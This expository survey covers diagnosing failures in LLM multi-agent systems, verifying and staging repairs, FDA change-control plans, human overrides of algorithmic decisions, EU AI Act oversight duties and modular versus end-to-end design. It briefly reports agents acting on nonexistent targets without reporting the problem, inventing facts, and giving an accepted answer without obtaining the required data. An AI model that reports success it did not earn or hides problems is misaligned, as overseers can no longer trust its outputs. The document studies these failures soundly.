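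*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the cause of a failed run as its earliest decisive mistake. A mistake is decisive if replacing the action at that step with a correct one would make the run succeed, with the earlier steps left unchanged and the later steps allowed to adapt.

Three experts applied this definition to 184 failed runs from 127 systems. This took them about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their judgments. Zhang and colleagues then had language models look for the mistake in each record by reading it whole, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

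Later work has improved on this:

| Study | Information available | Failures | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, May 2025 | Agents' outputs | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2026 | Outputs only | 220 | 54% | 17% |
| Same study | Full records | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Same study | Full records and re-runs | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Liao and colleagues, October 2026 | Outputs, hand-built system | 58 | 74.1% | 32.8% |
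| Same study | Outputs, automatically built systems | 126 | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected new failures and recorded everything each component had received, including its instructions and the messages it could see. An investigator who has only the outputs can see that an agent didn't use a fact, but can't tell whether the agent received it. The full records nearly doubled the accuracy of identifying the faulty step. This is a strong reason for an organisation that wants to repair its system later to record inputs as well as outputs from the beginning.

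Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In one system, the method located 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. A poor plan may look harmless until an agent has followed it for thirty steps.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts from the wrong answer and traces which earlier steps supplied the information behind it. A language model then reviews those steps in order and notes which ones introduced an error, passed it on or corrected it. The program also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same unsuccessful action. It selects at most four suspects, and the model judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed.

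Liao and colleagues used the same 184 failures as Zhang and colleagues, so the improvement is substantial. But the program still picks the wrong step at least half the time. Chance also explains part of the 50% for automatically built systems, whose runs are short enough that random guessing finds the right step 19.1% of the time. An engineer could use such a program to decide where to start reading, but shouldn't change a component based on its output alone.

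The answers these studies treat as correct are also open to dispute. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the experts' labels and considered 14 uncertain. Some runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In others, the orchestrator and the browsing agent were both at fault, because the orchestrator told the agent to click on something that didn't exist and the agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem.

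Which agent is to blame also depends on how the decisive mistake is defined. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second, fact-checking agent misses it. Under the definition of Zhang and colleagues, the invention is the decisive mistake, because it came first and correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still have succeeded until the check failed. An engineer doesn't have to choose between the definitions, because either repair might work. The better repair is the one that prevents more failures in other tasks.

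### Checking that the repair caused the success

To test whether a suspected step caused a failure, Ma and colleagues use a program that divides a failed run into separate attempts, picks a likely faulty step in each, and rewrites the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that point. The system then runs three times from each edit. On web research tasks, 17.6% to 27.5% of the edited attempts succeeded, and on school mathematics problems 49.0% did.

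A failed edit can also be informative. In one case, the program attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a file and instructed it to open the file. The agent did so and the task still failed. The diagnosis was wrong, because the agent had already opened that file the first time. Another case was inconclusive because the program instructed the agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down a single screen. After the researchers gave the agent a scrolling tool and better handling of PDF files, edited instructions could solve three previously inconclusive cases.

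A successful re-run is weaker evidence that a repair worked than it seems, because language models don't behave the same way every time. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failed runs from three systems. When they simply restarted the task, the same failure recurred only 67.97% of the time. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and in 39 cases at least one repetition failed.

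To tell whether a success came from the repair or from luck, they replayed the recorded messages up to the suspected step and let the system run freely only from there. The table shows how many of the 536 failures each method turned into successes.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again without changes | 3 | 6.90% |
| Start again after the system reflects on its answer | 3 | 4.29% |
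| Start again with advice from a critic | 3 | 3.73% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Intervene at a suspicious step, with advice on the problem | 1 | 20.15% |

The last method did far better with a single attempt than the others did with three, so luck can't explain most of its successes. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of choosing the right step from the effect of the advice, since the random interventions had neither. Each repaired run succeeded only once, and some would probably fail if repeated, given how often previously successful runs did.

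A correct answer may not mean that the fault is gone, so an engineer who checks only the answer could record a repair that never happened. In one task, the system had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years. The original run failed because the system never obtained the weather observations. In a plain re-run, it still didn't obtain them, but it gave the accepted answer, 30%, based on general historical patterns.

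### Releasing a repair in stages

All these experiments repair one run of one task. A lasting change also has to work on cases nobody has examined. Engineers usually test it in several steps, each of which can catch problems the previous one missed.

They would first test the repaired triage reader on its own, using X-rays that radiologists have labelled. The test set should include the old images as well as the kind that caused trouble. Sun and colleagues' retrained components improved on new commands but got worse on the original data, and testing only on the new commands would not have revealed the decline.

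The engineers next test the whole system, including the new reader, on past patients. They should look separately at the patients for whom the old system made the right decision. In the captioning study, the corrections mostly improved poor captions, but they made some satisfactory ones slightly worse. An average over all the cases can hide such damage. If an earlier change may have compensated for the fault, the engineers also have to test the combinations, as in the four rows of the triage table.

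Past records can't show how a new version performs on today's patients, so the hospital can then run it silently, as in the London mammography study, while the old version still makes the decisions. If the two versions give different results for 90 of 2,000 patients, clinicians can concentrate on those 90. But they will miss cases that both versions get wrong, and they won't learn how staff would react to the new decisions.

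A staged release introduces the new version in one ward before the others. How much reassurance this gives depends on the number of patients. If a serious error occurs in 1% of cases, the probability of seeing none among 300 patients is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A trial of 300 patients with no serious errors is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, but it can't rule out a rate of 0.2%, which would take about 1,500 patients without a serious error. Waymo installed its school-bus software in stages over less than two weeks, which may be too short for a rare situation to arise.

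The hospital needs a quick way to return to the old version if something goes wrong, as OpenAI had with GPT-4o. Engineers call this a rollback, and it needs care when components depend on each other. Suppose the hospital has repaired the reader and raised the threshold back to 0.20, and then the new reader breaks down. Restoring only the old reader would pair it with the 0.20 threshold, the worst combination in the triage table, with a loss of 1,420. The hospital should also restore the threshold of 0.14. A rollback can't undo decisions that have already taken effect, so someone would have to contact the patients whom the system had wrongly sent home.

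This is much easier with a change log, which records what changed, when, who approved it and why. The reason matters most, because someone who repairs the reader a year later needs to know that the threshold was lowered to compensate for its errors. The entry should therefore be "threshold lowered because the reader misses consolidation; review after repair" rather than just "threshold lowered to 0.14". GAM Changer's notes serve the same purpose for edits to additive models. The log should also list which versions of the components were used together, so that people can restore the combination that worked.

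### Approving changes in advance

Some systems also need a regulator's permission. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many kinds of medical software before they go on the market. If the manufacturer later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally has to apply again. This requirement protects patients from careless changes, but it can delay useful repairs and discourage manufacturers from making small improvements.

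Congress gave the FDA explicit authority in 2022 to approve certain changes in advance, under what it calls a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan together with the product. According to the guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024 for software that uses AI, a plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
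- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results that a new version must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the planned changes affect one another.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. A version that fails the agreed tests stays out of use. The ordinary rules apply to any other change, and the product has to keep its approved purpose.

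If the triage system were such a product, its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the reader on images from new X-ray machines. The protocol could require the retrained reader to find at least 90% of consolidations on a fixed test set and to do no worse than the old one at any participating hospital. A separate entry could allow the manufacturer to move the threshold between 0.15 and 0.25. The manufacturer would need a new application to extend the system to children, because the FDA had reviewed it only for adults.

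Setting the tests in advance prevents the manufacturer from lowering the standard after a disappointing result. The requirement to consider how changes affect one another is also useful in the triage example, where a new reader and a new threshold can each look pointless or harmful alone. But a plan can cover only foreseen changes. Retraining the reader to recognise the four existing findings is easy to anticipate, but if clinicians discover that the system doesn't check for fluid around the lung, adding it as a fifth finding would probably fall outside the plan, and the manufacturer would have to ask the FDA whether it needs a new review.

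## How well people judge when to adjust

A clinician who doubts the system's decision about one patient may have only a few minutes to decide whether to adjust it and nobody to check her reasoning, whereas a manufacturer can test a retrained component for months before releasing it. Adjustments like the clinician's improve the results only if the errors they remove outweigh the errors they add.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of these errors but also reverses 50 correct decisions. That leaves 110 errors, 10 more than without her review, even though she corrected 40% of the errors and left 94% of the correct decisions unchanged.

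Let e be the share of decisions the system gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that she reverses. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

With e = 0.10 and c = 0.40, f has to stay below 4.4%, but hers was 5.6%. If the system improves until it gets only 2% of decisions wrong, f has to stay below 0.8%, so reviewers need to be more selective as a system gets better.

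This count treats all errors as equally bad. If the 40 corrected errors were severe cases that the triage system would have sent home, and the 50 new errors were needless admissions, the review was worthwhile. If a missed case is four times as bad as a needless admission, the review prevented harm equal to 160 needless admissions and added 50.

Adjusting a numerical forecast helps if the new figure is closer to the actual result. If a shop's program forecasts sales of 100 and the shop sells 120, raising the forecast to 130 improves it, but raising it to 150 makes it worse, even though the direction was right.

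### Forecasts and overrides in companies

Many companies use a statistical program to forecast the sales of each product and then have staff adjust some of the figures, for instance to account for a coming promotion. In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) studied 66,068 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. Staff had adjusted 61% to 92% of the forecasts at the manufacturers and 8% to 14% in the retailer's two product groups.

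The table gives the average gap between forecast and actual sales as a percentage of actual sales, leaving out the most extreme values.

| Adjustments | Number | Error before | Error after | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 50.6% |
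| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 20.5% |

Downward adjustments helped considerably, while upward ones increased the average error. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism, because staff often expected sales increases that didn't happen. Their later journal article, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), also reports that upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy and more often went in the wrong direction.

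The averages make the manufacturers' upward adjustments look worse than most of them probably were. A forecast that is too high can miss by several hundred percent of actual sales, but one that is too low can miss by at most 100%, so a few forecasts that are far too high can dominate the average. The manufacturers' median error fell from 20.2% to 17.6% after upward adjustments. The retailer's rose from 21.2% to 43.2%, so a few extreme cases can't explain the harm there.

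Larger adjustments went in the right direction more often than smaller ones. At the manufacturers, 74% of larger upward adjustments did, compared with 55% of smaller ones. At the retailer, the shares were 61% and 36%, so most of its small upward adjustments went in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues suggest that people make large changes when they have reliable information and small ones when they don't. But large adjustments tended to go too far. A company could therefore discourage small changes and ask a second person to check the size of large upward ones.

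At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate on average than the program's forecasts, whether or not staff had adjusted them. This comparison slightly favours the simple method, because the latest sales figures were still provisional when staff made their forecasts. Even so, changing the forecasting method might have helped more than thousands of individual adjustments.

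Overrides can also reduce profits. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha found that merchants at a car parts retailer significantly reduced the profitability of the software's decisions by overriding them. The merchants did better than the software with products whose sales were still growing, but worse with mature and declining ones. This is probably because the software has little sales history for a new product, while a merchant may already know why customers want it.

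### Willingness to use a system and the accuracy of the results

A company could respond to these results by forbidding adjustments, but its staff might then ignore the system. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the human alternative. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and points to the widespread use of services such as Google Search and Netflix. This is compatible with algorithm aversion, because most participants in the original aversion research also chose the algorithm if they hadn't yet seen how it performed.

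*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether a little control makes people more willing to use an imperfect model. Participants predicted high-school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test and earned more for accurate predictions. They knew that a statistical model was available and that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

In the first study, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. The second study, with 816 people, varied the limit and found that its size made little difference. When the limit was 10 or 5 percentiles, 71% chose the model, and when it was 2, 68% did, compared with 47% when people couldn't change the forecasts at all.

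The participants who could make adjustments also predicted more accurately, but mainly because more of them used the model. A third study, with 818 people, separated the effect of adjusting forecasts from the effect of using the model by making everyone use it in the first round. Participants who could not change the model's forecasts did significantly better than those who could adjust them freely, and about as well as those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles.

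In the second round, participants chose their own method:

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, with adjustments of up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.20 |
| Model, with unlimited adjustments | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

The difference between the top two rows could easily be due to chance, and people who chose different methods may have differed in other ways. The results suggest that limited adjustments make a model more acceptable without making it much less accurate. There is no evidence here that the adjustments improve the model, and there was little reason to expect them to, since participants had no information about the students beyond what the model used.

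People also want control over forecasts made by other people. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants another person's forecasts instead of a model's. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised acceptance from 21% to 41% for the person's forecasts and from 46% to 69% for the model's.

### Call workers with faulty risk scores

A software fault in Pennsylvania allowed researchers to study how experienced staff respond to wrong scores on the job. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) analysed 11,802 reports of possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County. Call workers decided which reports the county should investigate. From August 2016, a program showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records. If a child's score for the risk of having to leave home was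 18 or higher, the program marked the investigation as mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

Because of the fault, the model sometimes received zeros where a family's records contained other values. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Most were identical or close, but some differed enough to change whether an investigation was mandatory.

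The call workers partly made up for the errors. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose for investigation almost 60% of those with scores that were too low and about 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and 15% of the others. These outcomes support the call workers' judgment, but they don't cover families whose reports the call workers had dismissed.

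Workers had more trouble with scores that were too high. They chose 66% of all reports marked as mandatory and 57% of those that the program had marked by mistake. In the middle range of scores, they didn't clearly treat inflated scores differently from correct ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could listen to the call and look up the correct records themselves. They had also learned the job before the score was introduced. New staff who have always worked with the score might not do as well, but the study couldn't test this.

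The workers may not have realised that a score was wrong. A worker who hears a caller describe a serious danger can order an investigation without thinking about the model. Their overrides also left the faulty inputs in place for the next call. If workers had recorded why they disagreed with each score, somebody might have noticed that the disagreements often involved the same missing records.

### Experiments on people working with AI

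*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tests whether people and AI usually do better together by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation so that experiments with different scales can be compared.

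People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for several tasks:

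| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. The hotel reviewers could improve on their own judgment by listening to the AI, but they couldn't tell which of its answers to reject.

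The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). They combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results included the AI's performance on its own.

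AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, too few to rule out a fair number of mistakes. But two largely separate collections of studies, one assembled by hand, led to the same conclusion. In both analyses, results also varied widely between experiments, so an average can't predict how well a particular hospital's clinicians would do.

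### What separates helpful from harmful adjustments

The clearest difference is whether the person knows something relevant that the system doesn't. The call workers had correct records, and merchants may have known why a new product was selling. A triage doctor may know that the patient takes drugs that the four findings don't cover.

Without such knowledge, an adjustment may count the same evidence twice. For the patient with only low oxygen, the model estimates a risk of 0.142, having already multiplied the odds by 3.3 because of the oxygen level. A doctor who finds 0.142 too low "given how low the oxygen is" and multiplies the odds by 3.3 again gets a risk of 0.354 and admits the patient without any new evidence. Fildes and colleagues cite experiments in which forecasters adjusted figures even though they had no extra information, apparently because they saw patterns in random fluctuations.

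Feedback often fails to teach people which of their adjustments work. In another experiment that Fildes and colleagues cite, people kept making harmful adjustments even though a display showed that these were reducing accuracy and costing them money. At the manufacturers, 33% of the adjustments that followed one in the wrong direction were also in the wrong direction, about the same as the overall rate of 31.6%. Forecasters may also be optimistic for reasons that accuracy reports won't change. In an earlier survey at a multinational company, 92% thought organisational politics influenced their forecasts.

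Feedback in a hospital can be much less complete than sales figures, which arrive soon and cover every product. If a doctor overrides the system and admits a patient who recovers, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered at home. Even so, separate results for each kind of override, such as overrides for patients on particular drugs, would be more useful than a single accuracy figure, because they could show which reasons for overriding tend to be good.

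People also need time to find and weigh the information. According to the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely too heavily on a system's advice. This over-reliance, known as automation bias, includes failing to act because the system raised no alarm and following a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The review also reports that people are less prone to this bias when they have to answer for their decisions.

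Seeing a recommendation first can influence a person's judgment. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, people who saw the model's forecast before making their own differed from it by 8.18 percentiles on average, compared with 18.66 for people who forecast without seeing it. Staying close to the model helped in that experiment because the model forecast better than the participants did. If a score were faulty, people who stayed close to it would carry the fault into their decisions.

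A hospital could ask clinicians to record their own estimate before they see the system's. This would provide an independent check, but it takes time and could reduce accuracy if clinicians then stick to a worse estimate. Doing this for only a random sample of patients would be a sensible compromise, since the purpose is to find out whether clinicians notice the system's errors.

### Correcting a component instead of the final decision

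Most of this research concerns the final output. In more than 95% of the systems in Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their combined effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative. In the 2026 analysis, dividing up the work was associated with better results (p = 0.031), but the studies that divided it may also have differed in other ways.

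The company forecasts are a partial exception, because a company uses a sales forecast to decide how much stock to order, so the forecast isn't itself the final decision. Someone who adjusts it is changing one component's output, much like a doctor who replaces p in the triage system. The study shows that people can make a component's output worse even when they have some relevant information. It didn't measure whether the companies ended up with too much or too little stock.

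People should arguably do better with intermediate findings than with final predictions. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish between diagnosing what is already true and predicting what hasn't happened yet. An X-ray can show a radiologist whether there is consolidation, but even an excellent doctor can't know which patients will become seriously ill. If people help most where they are better than the system, as Vaccaro and colleagues found, they should correct the findings they can judge more reliably than the reader.

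But there is little direct evidence for this. The clinicians who corrected concepts in Furby and colleagues' study were no more accurate than those who didn't, and the remote agent in Austin gave a wrong answer to a narrow question about a school bus.

Correcting a finding can at least limit the damage from a mistake. For example, a triage patient with no findings has an estimated risk of 0.047. If a clinician wrongly marks consolidation, the estimated risk rises to 0.182 and the system still sends the patient home, whereas a mistaken override would admit the patient. This limit is similar to the 10-percentile cap on adjustments in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. It also blocks some justified changes, so clinicians still need to be able to override the system.

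A hospital should judge corrections by their effect on admissions, not by how many were right, because some corrections don't change the decision. Even an accurate correction can make a decision worse because of leakage or offsetting errors.

Showing people the intermediate values may also change how they work. Allegheny County's call workers saw the score but not the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of inputs might have let workers spot the fault. But workers might also have trusted the list and stopped consulting the original records they had used to compensate for the fault. An interface that links each finding to its source, such as the X-ray or the family's file, would make the finding easier to check.

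### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

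- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

At least two qualified people must confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. Some law-enforcement, migration, border-control and asylum uses are exempt.

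These duties don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I. An amending law postponed the Annex III rules from 2 August 2026.

According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, an Annex III system already on the market before the new date comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A large standing change could therefore bring an older system under the Act, which might discourage some owners from making needed repairs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

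The evidence supports giving people the power to override. Without it, Allegheny County's call workers could not have made up for scores that were too low. But the merchants had the same kind of power and reduced profits by using it. Under Article 14, oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks, and an override button alone doesn't show that oversight does this.

The duty concerning over-reliance addresses only one of the two mistakes people make. The staff who made too many upward adjustments to sales forecasts relied on the system too little. A warning about over-reliance could even increase errors. Suppose the reviewer with 1,000 decisions relies less on the system after training on automation bias. She now corrects 50 errors instead of 40, but reverses 70 correct decisions instead of 50, so the total number of errors rises from 110 to 120.

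Awareness also does little for someone without the time or information to check a decision. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. The child-welfare study supports their point about context, because the call workers' experience, time and access to records depended largely on the county that used the tool rather than the people who built the model.

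Regulators will also find it hard to judge whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that clear standards are still lacking, both for effective oversight and for when someone has recognised automation bias. One practical test would be to give reviewers past cases with known outcomes, some of which the system decided correctly and some incorrectly, and count how many errors they correct and how many they introduce.

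Such a test has to be fairly large. If a reviewer wrongly reverses about 5% of 100 correct decisions, the margin of error would be roughly four percentage points either way, which is too wide to tell whether she stays below the 4.4% limit in the opening example. With about 1,300 correct decisions, the margin would shrink to 1.2 points. Few reviewers could work through that many cases for a test, so a deployer would probably have to combine several people's results or collect them over months of ordinary work.

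## What dividing a system into components costs in performance

A radiologist can correct a consolidation mark only because the triage system's developers put one between the X-ray and the risk estimate. A network that goes straight from the X-ray and chart to a decision could use details that the four marks leave out, so it might do better without any correction, though it might do worse with limited data.

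### Three sources of lost accuracy

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, name three weaknesses of modular driving systems: lost information, compounding errors and mismatched objectives.

They illustrate how context can be lost by comparing a highway with a traffic jam in one lane to a street outside a school where lessons have just ended. A perception component could report much the same free space on both roads. A planner that receives only this free space has no basis for slowing down for children who may step out between parked cars. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives the example of object detectors, which typically pass on only a box and a label for each object.

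Errors can also accumulate. If three components are each right in 95% of cases, and their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.95³, or 85.7%, of cases. With ten such components, all ten are right in 59.9% of cases. Real errors are rarely independent. If the three components always failed on the same difficult cases, all three would be right in 95% of cases. If no two ever failed on the same case, all three would be right in 85%. As in the triage example, the final decision can be right even when a component is wrong.

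Training each component for its own task creates mismatched objectives. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that the measures used to train a detector may have little to do with planning. Suppose a test contains 100 nearby vehicles and 100 distant ones. Detector A finds 95 of each, while detector B finds 99 of the nearby vehicles and 89 of the distant ones. A finds more vehicles overall, 190 against 188, but misses five nearby vehicles, while B misses one. B is probably better for a car that has to brake in time, and training the whole system on how well it drives would favour B.

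### Why the best possible decision isn't the whole story

An interface can never improve the best possible decision. Let x be everything in the X-ray and the chart, c = g(x) the marks computed from it, and L(d, y) the loss from decision d when the outcome is y. Any rule f that decides from the marks also gives a rule for deciding from x: compute g(x), then apply f. The rules that use x therefore include every rule that uses only the marks, and the best rule in the larger set can't be worse:

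min over h of E[L(h(x), y)] ≤ min over f of E[L(f(g(x)), y)]

Here h is any rule that decides from x, and E is the average over all future cases.

Suppose 1,000 patients have low oxygen as their only mark, and 142 of them will fall seriously ill if sent home. An X-ray shows that 400 of them also have fluid around the lung, which isn't one of the four marks. Among these 400, 92 will fall seriously ill, compared with 50 of the other 600. If the hospital uses only the marks, it has to make the same decision for all 1,000. The better option is to send them home, for a loss of 142 × 4 = 568. If it also uses the X-ray, it can admit just the 400, which leads to 308 needless admissions and 50 missed cases, for a loss of 308 + 50 × 4 = 508.

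Losing information doesn't always change the decision. If the patients with fluid had a risk of 0.18, still below the threshold of 0.20, the hospital would send everyone home whether or not it knew about the fluid.

The inequality compares the best possible rules, but developers have to find a rule from a limited number of examples. Suppose the best rule based on the X-ray would be wrong in 5% of cases, and the best rule based on the marks in 8%. If limited data adds 7 points to the end-to-end network's error but only 2 to the modular system's, the network will be wrong in 12% of cases and the modular system in 10%. This would fit the experiments with concept bottleneck models, in which the bottleneck reduced accuracy on bird photographs but not on knee X-rays.

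The inequality also doesn't apply when a person adds information that isn't in x. A doctor who examines the patient before correcting a mark may know something that no network could have learned from the X-ray and chart.

### When intermediate steps save data

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, argue that dividing a system can greatly reduce the data needed to make very rare failures rarer still. Both worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. If an end-to-end system fails once in a billion cases, engineers need on the order of a billion cases just to see one failure. But if a failure requires several components to fail at once, engineers can test each component and multiply the results:

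P(all T components fail) ≤ c^T × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Each p is the probability that one component fails. The constant c, which is separate from the marks above, limits how much more likely a failure becomes when other components have already failed. With three components that each fail once in a million cases and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10^−18.

Suppose engineers test a camera detector and a radar detector on 100,000 examples and see no failures. With c = 1 and 95% confidence, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula gives an upper limit of about 1 in 46 million on the probability that both fail together. For a single end-to-end system with no failures on the same examples, the limit would be about 1 in 8,300.

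The weak point is c. Suppose the camera and the radar each miss one vehicle in a million, but the radar misses a tenth of the vehicles the camera misses. Both sensors will then miss the same vehicle one time in 10 million, rather than the one in a trillion expected if their failures were independent. To measure this dependence, engineers would need to observe the camera's rare failures, and the method was supposed to make that observation unnecessary.

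The formula also assumes that components back each other up. In a chain such as the triage system, one wrong mark can be enough to cause a wrong decision, so the components' failure probabilities tend to add up instead of multiplying. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that the system almost never fails when all its components work, and give a sudden tyre explosion as an exception. Waymo's school-bus fault, which came from how new predictions interacted with an existing feature, is a more ordinary exception. The argument therefore supports redundancy better than it supports modularity in general.

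*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies how many training examples a model needs when it reaches an answer by repeating one learned step T times. The number doesn't grow with T if the examples show every intermediate step, but it can grow in proportion to T if they show only the final answer. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) adds that, for some simple models, learning from final answers is computationally hard even when learning the individual step is easy.

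End-to-end learning sometimes needs fewer examples than learning the intermediate steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a set of rules whose first steps differ but which all give the same answer after two steps. An end-to-end learner therefore needs no examples, while learning the step itself may take a great many. These results concern a single repeated step, so they apply only loosely to a system with different components. They suggest that intermediate labels are most useful when the answer depends on the intermediate steps.

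Such labels cost money, and end-to-end training doesn't need them. But components have practical advantages. A hospital can use the same X-ray reader for several diseases, for instance. Ullrich and colleagues point out that fixed interfaces let engineers test and update one part of a driving system without revalidating the whole, as long as the new part meets its specification. They add, however, that the more a car's predictions and plans influence each other, the less engineers can learn from testing them separately.

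### UniAD and joint training

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, tried to keep readable intermediate results while training the components together. Their system, UniAD, works in four stages:

1. A network combines the images from several cameras into a representation of the scene from above.
2. One component tracks other road users, and another maps lanes and crossings.
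3. A third component forecasts where each road user may go, and a fourth forecasts which areas will be occupied.
4. The planner proposes a path and then moves it away from areas that the fourth component expects to be occupied.

Queries, which are learned lists of numbers, connect the components. A query can hold more information about a vehicle than a box and a label, so less is lost between components. People can still look at the boxes, lanes and forecasts that the components produce from their queries. Hu and colleagues first trained tracking and mapping together, then the whole system, with separate training targets for the intermediate tasks and the plan.

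They also trained versions with fewer components or different connections:

| Version | Average distance from the human driver's path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner only | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| All five tasks, as separate branches of one network | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| Planner connected to tracking, mapping and motion forecasts | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| All five components connected | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

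The intermediate tasks helped only when their results reached the planner. But no version in the table used separately trained components, so the table can't show how much joint training improved on an ordinary modular system. The full version also learned from vehicle and lane labels that the planner-only version didn't have.

The test was limited because it was open-loop, meaning it compared the planned path with a recorded drive. The car never follows its own plan in such a test, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) notes that UniAD had not yet been demonstrated in a closed-loop test, where the car's actions affect what happens next. Guan and colleagues cite *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) for the finding that a model can do well in open-loop tests by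 relying heavily on the car's own motion instead of what its cameras show.

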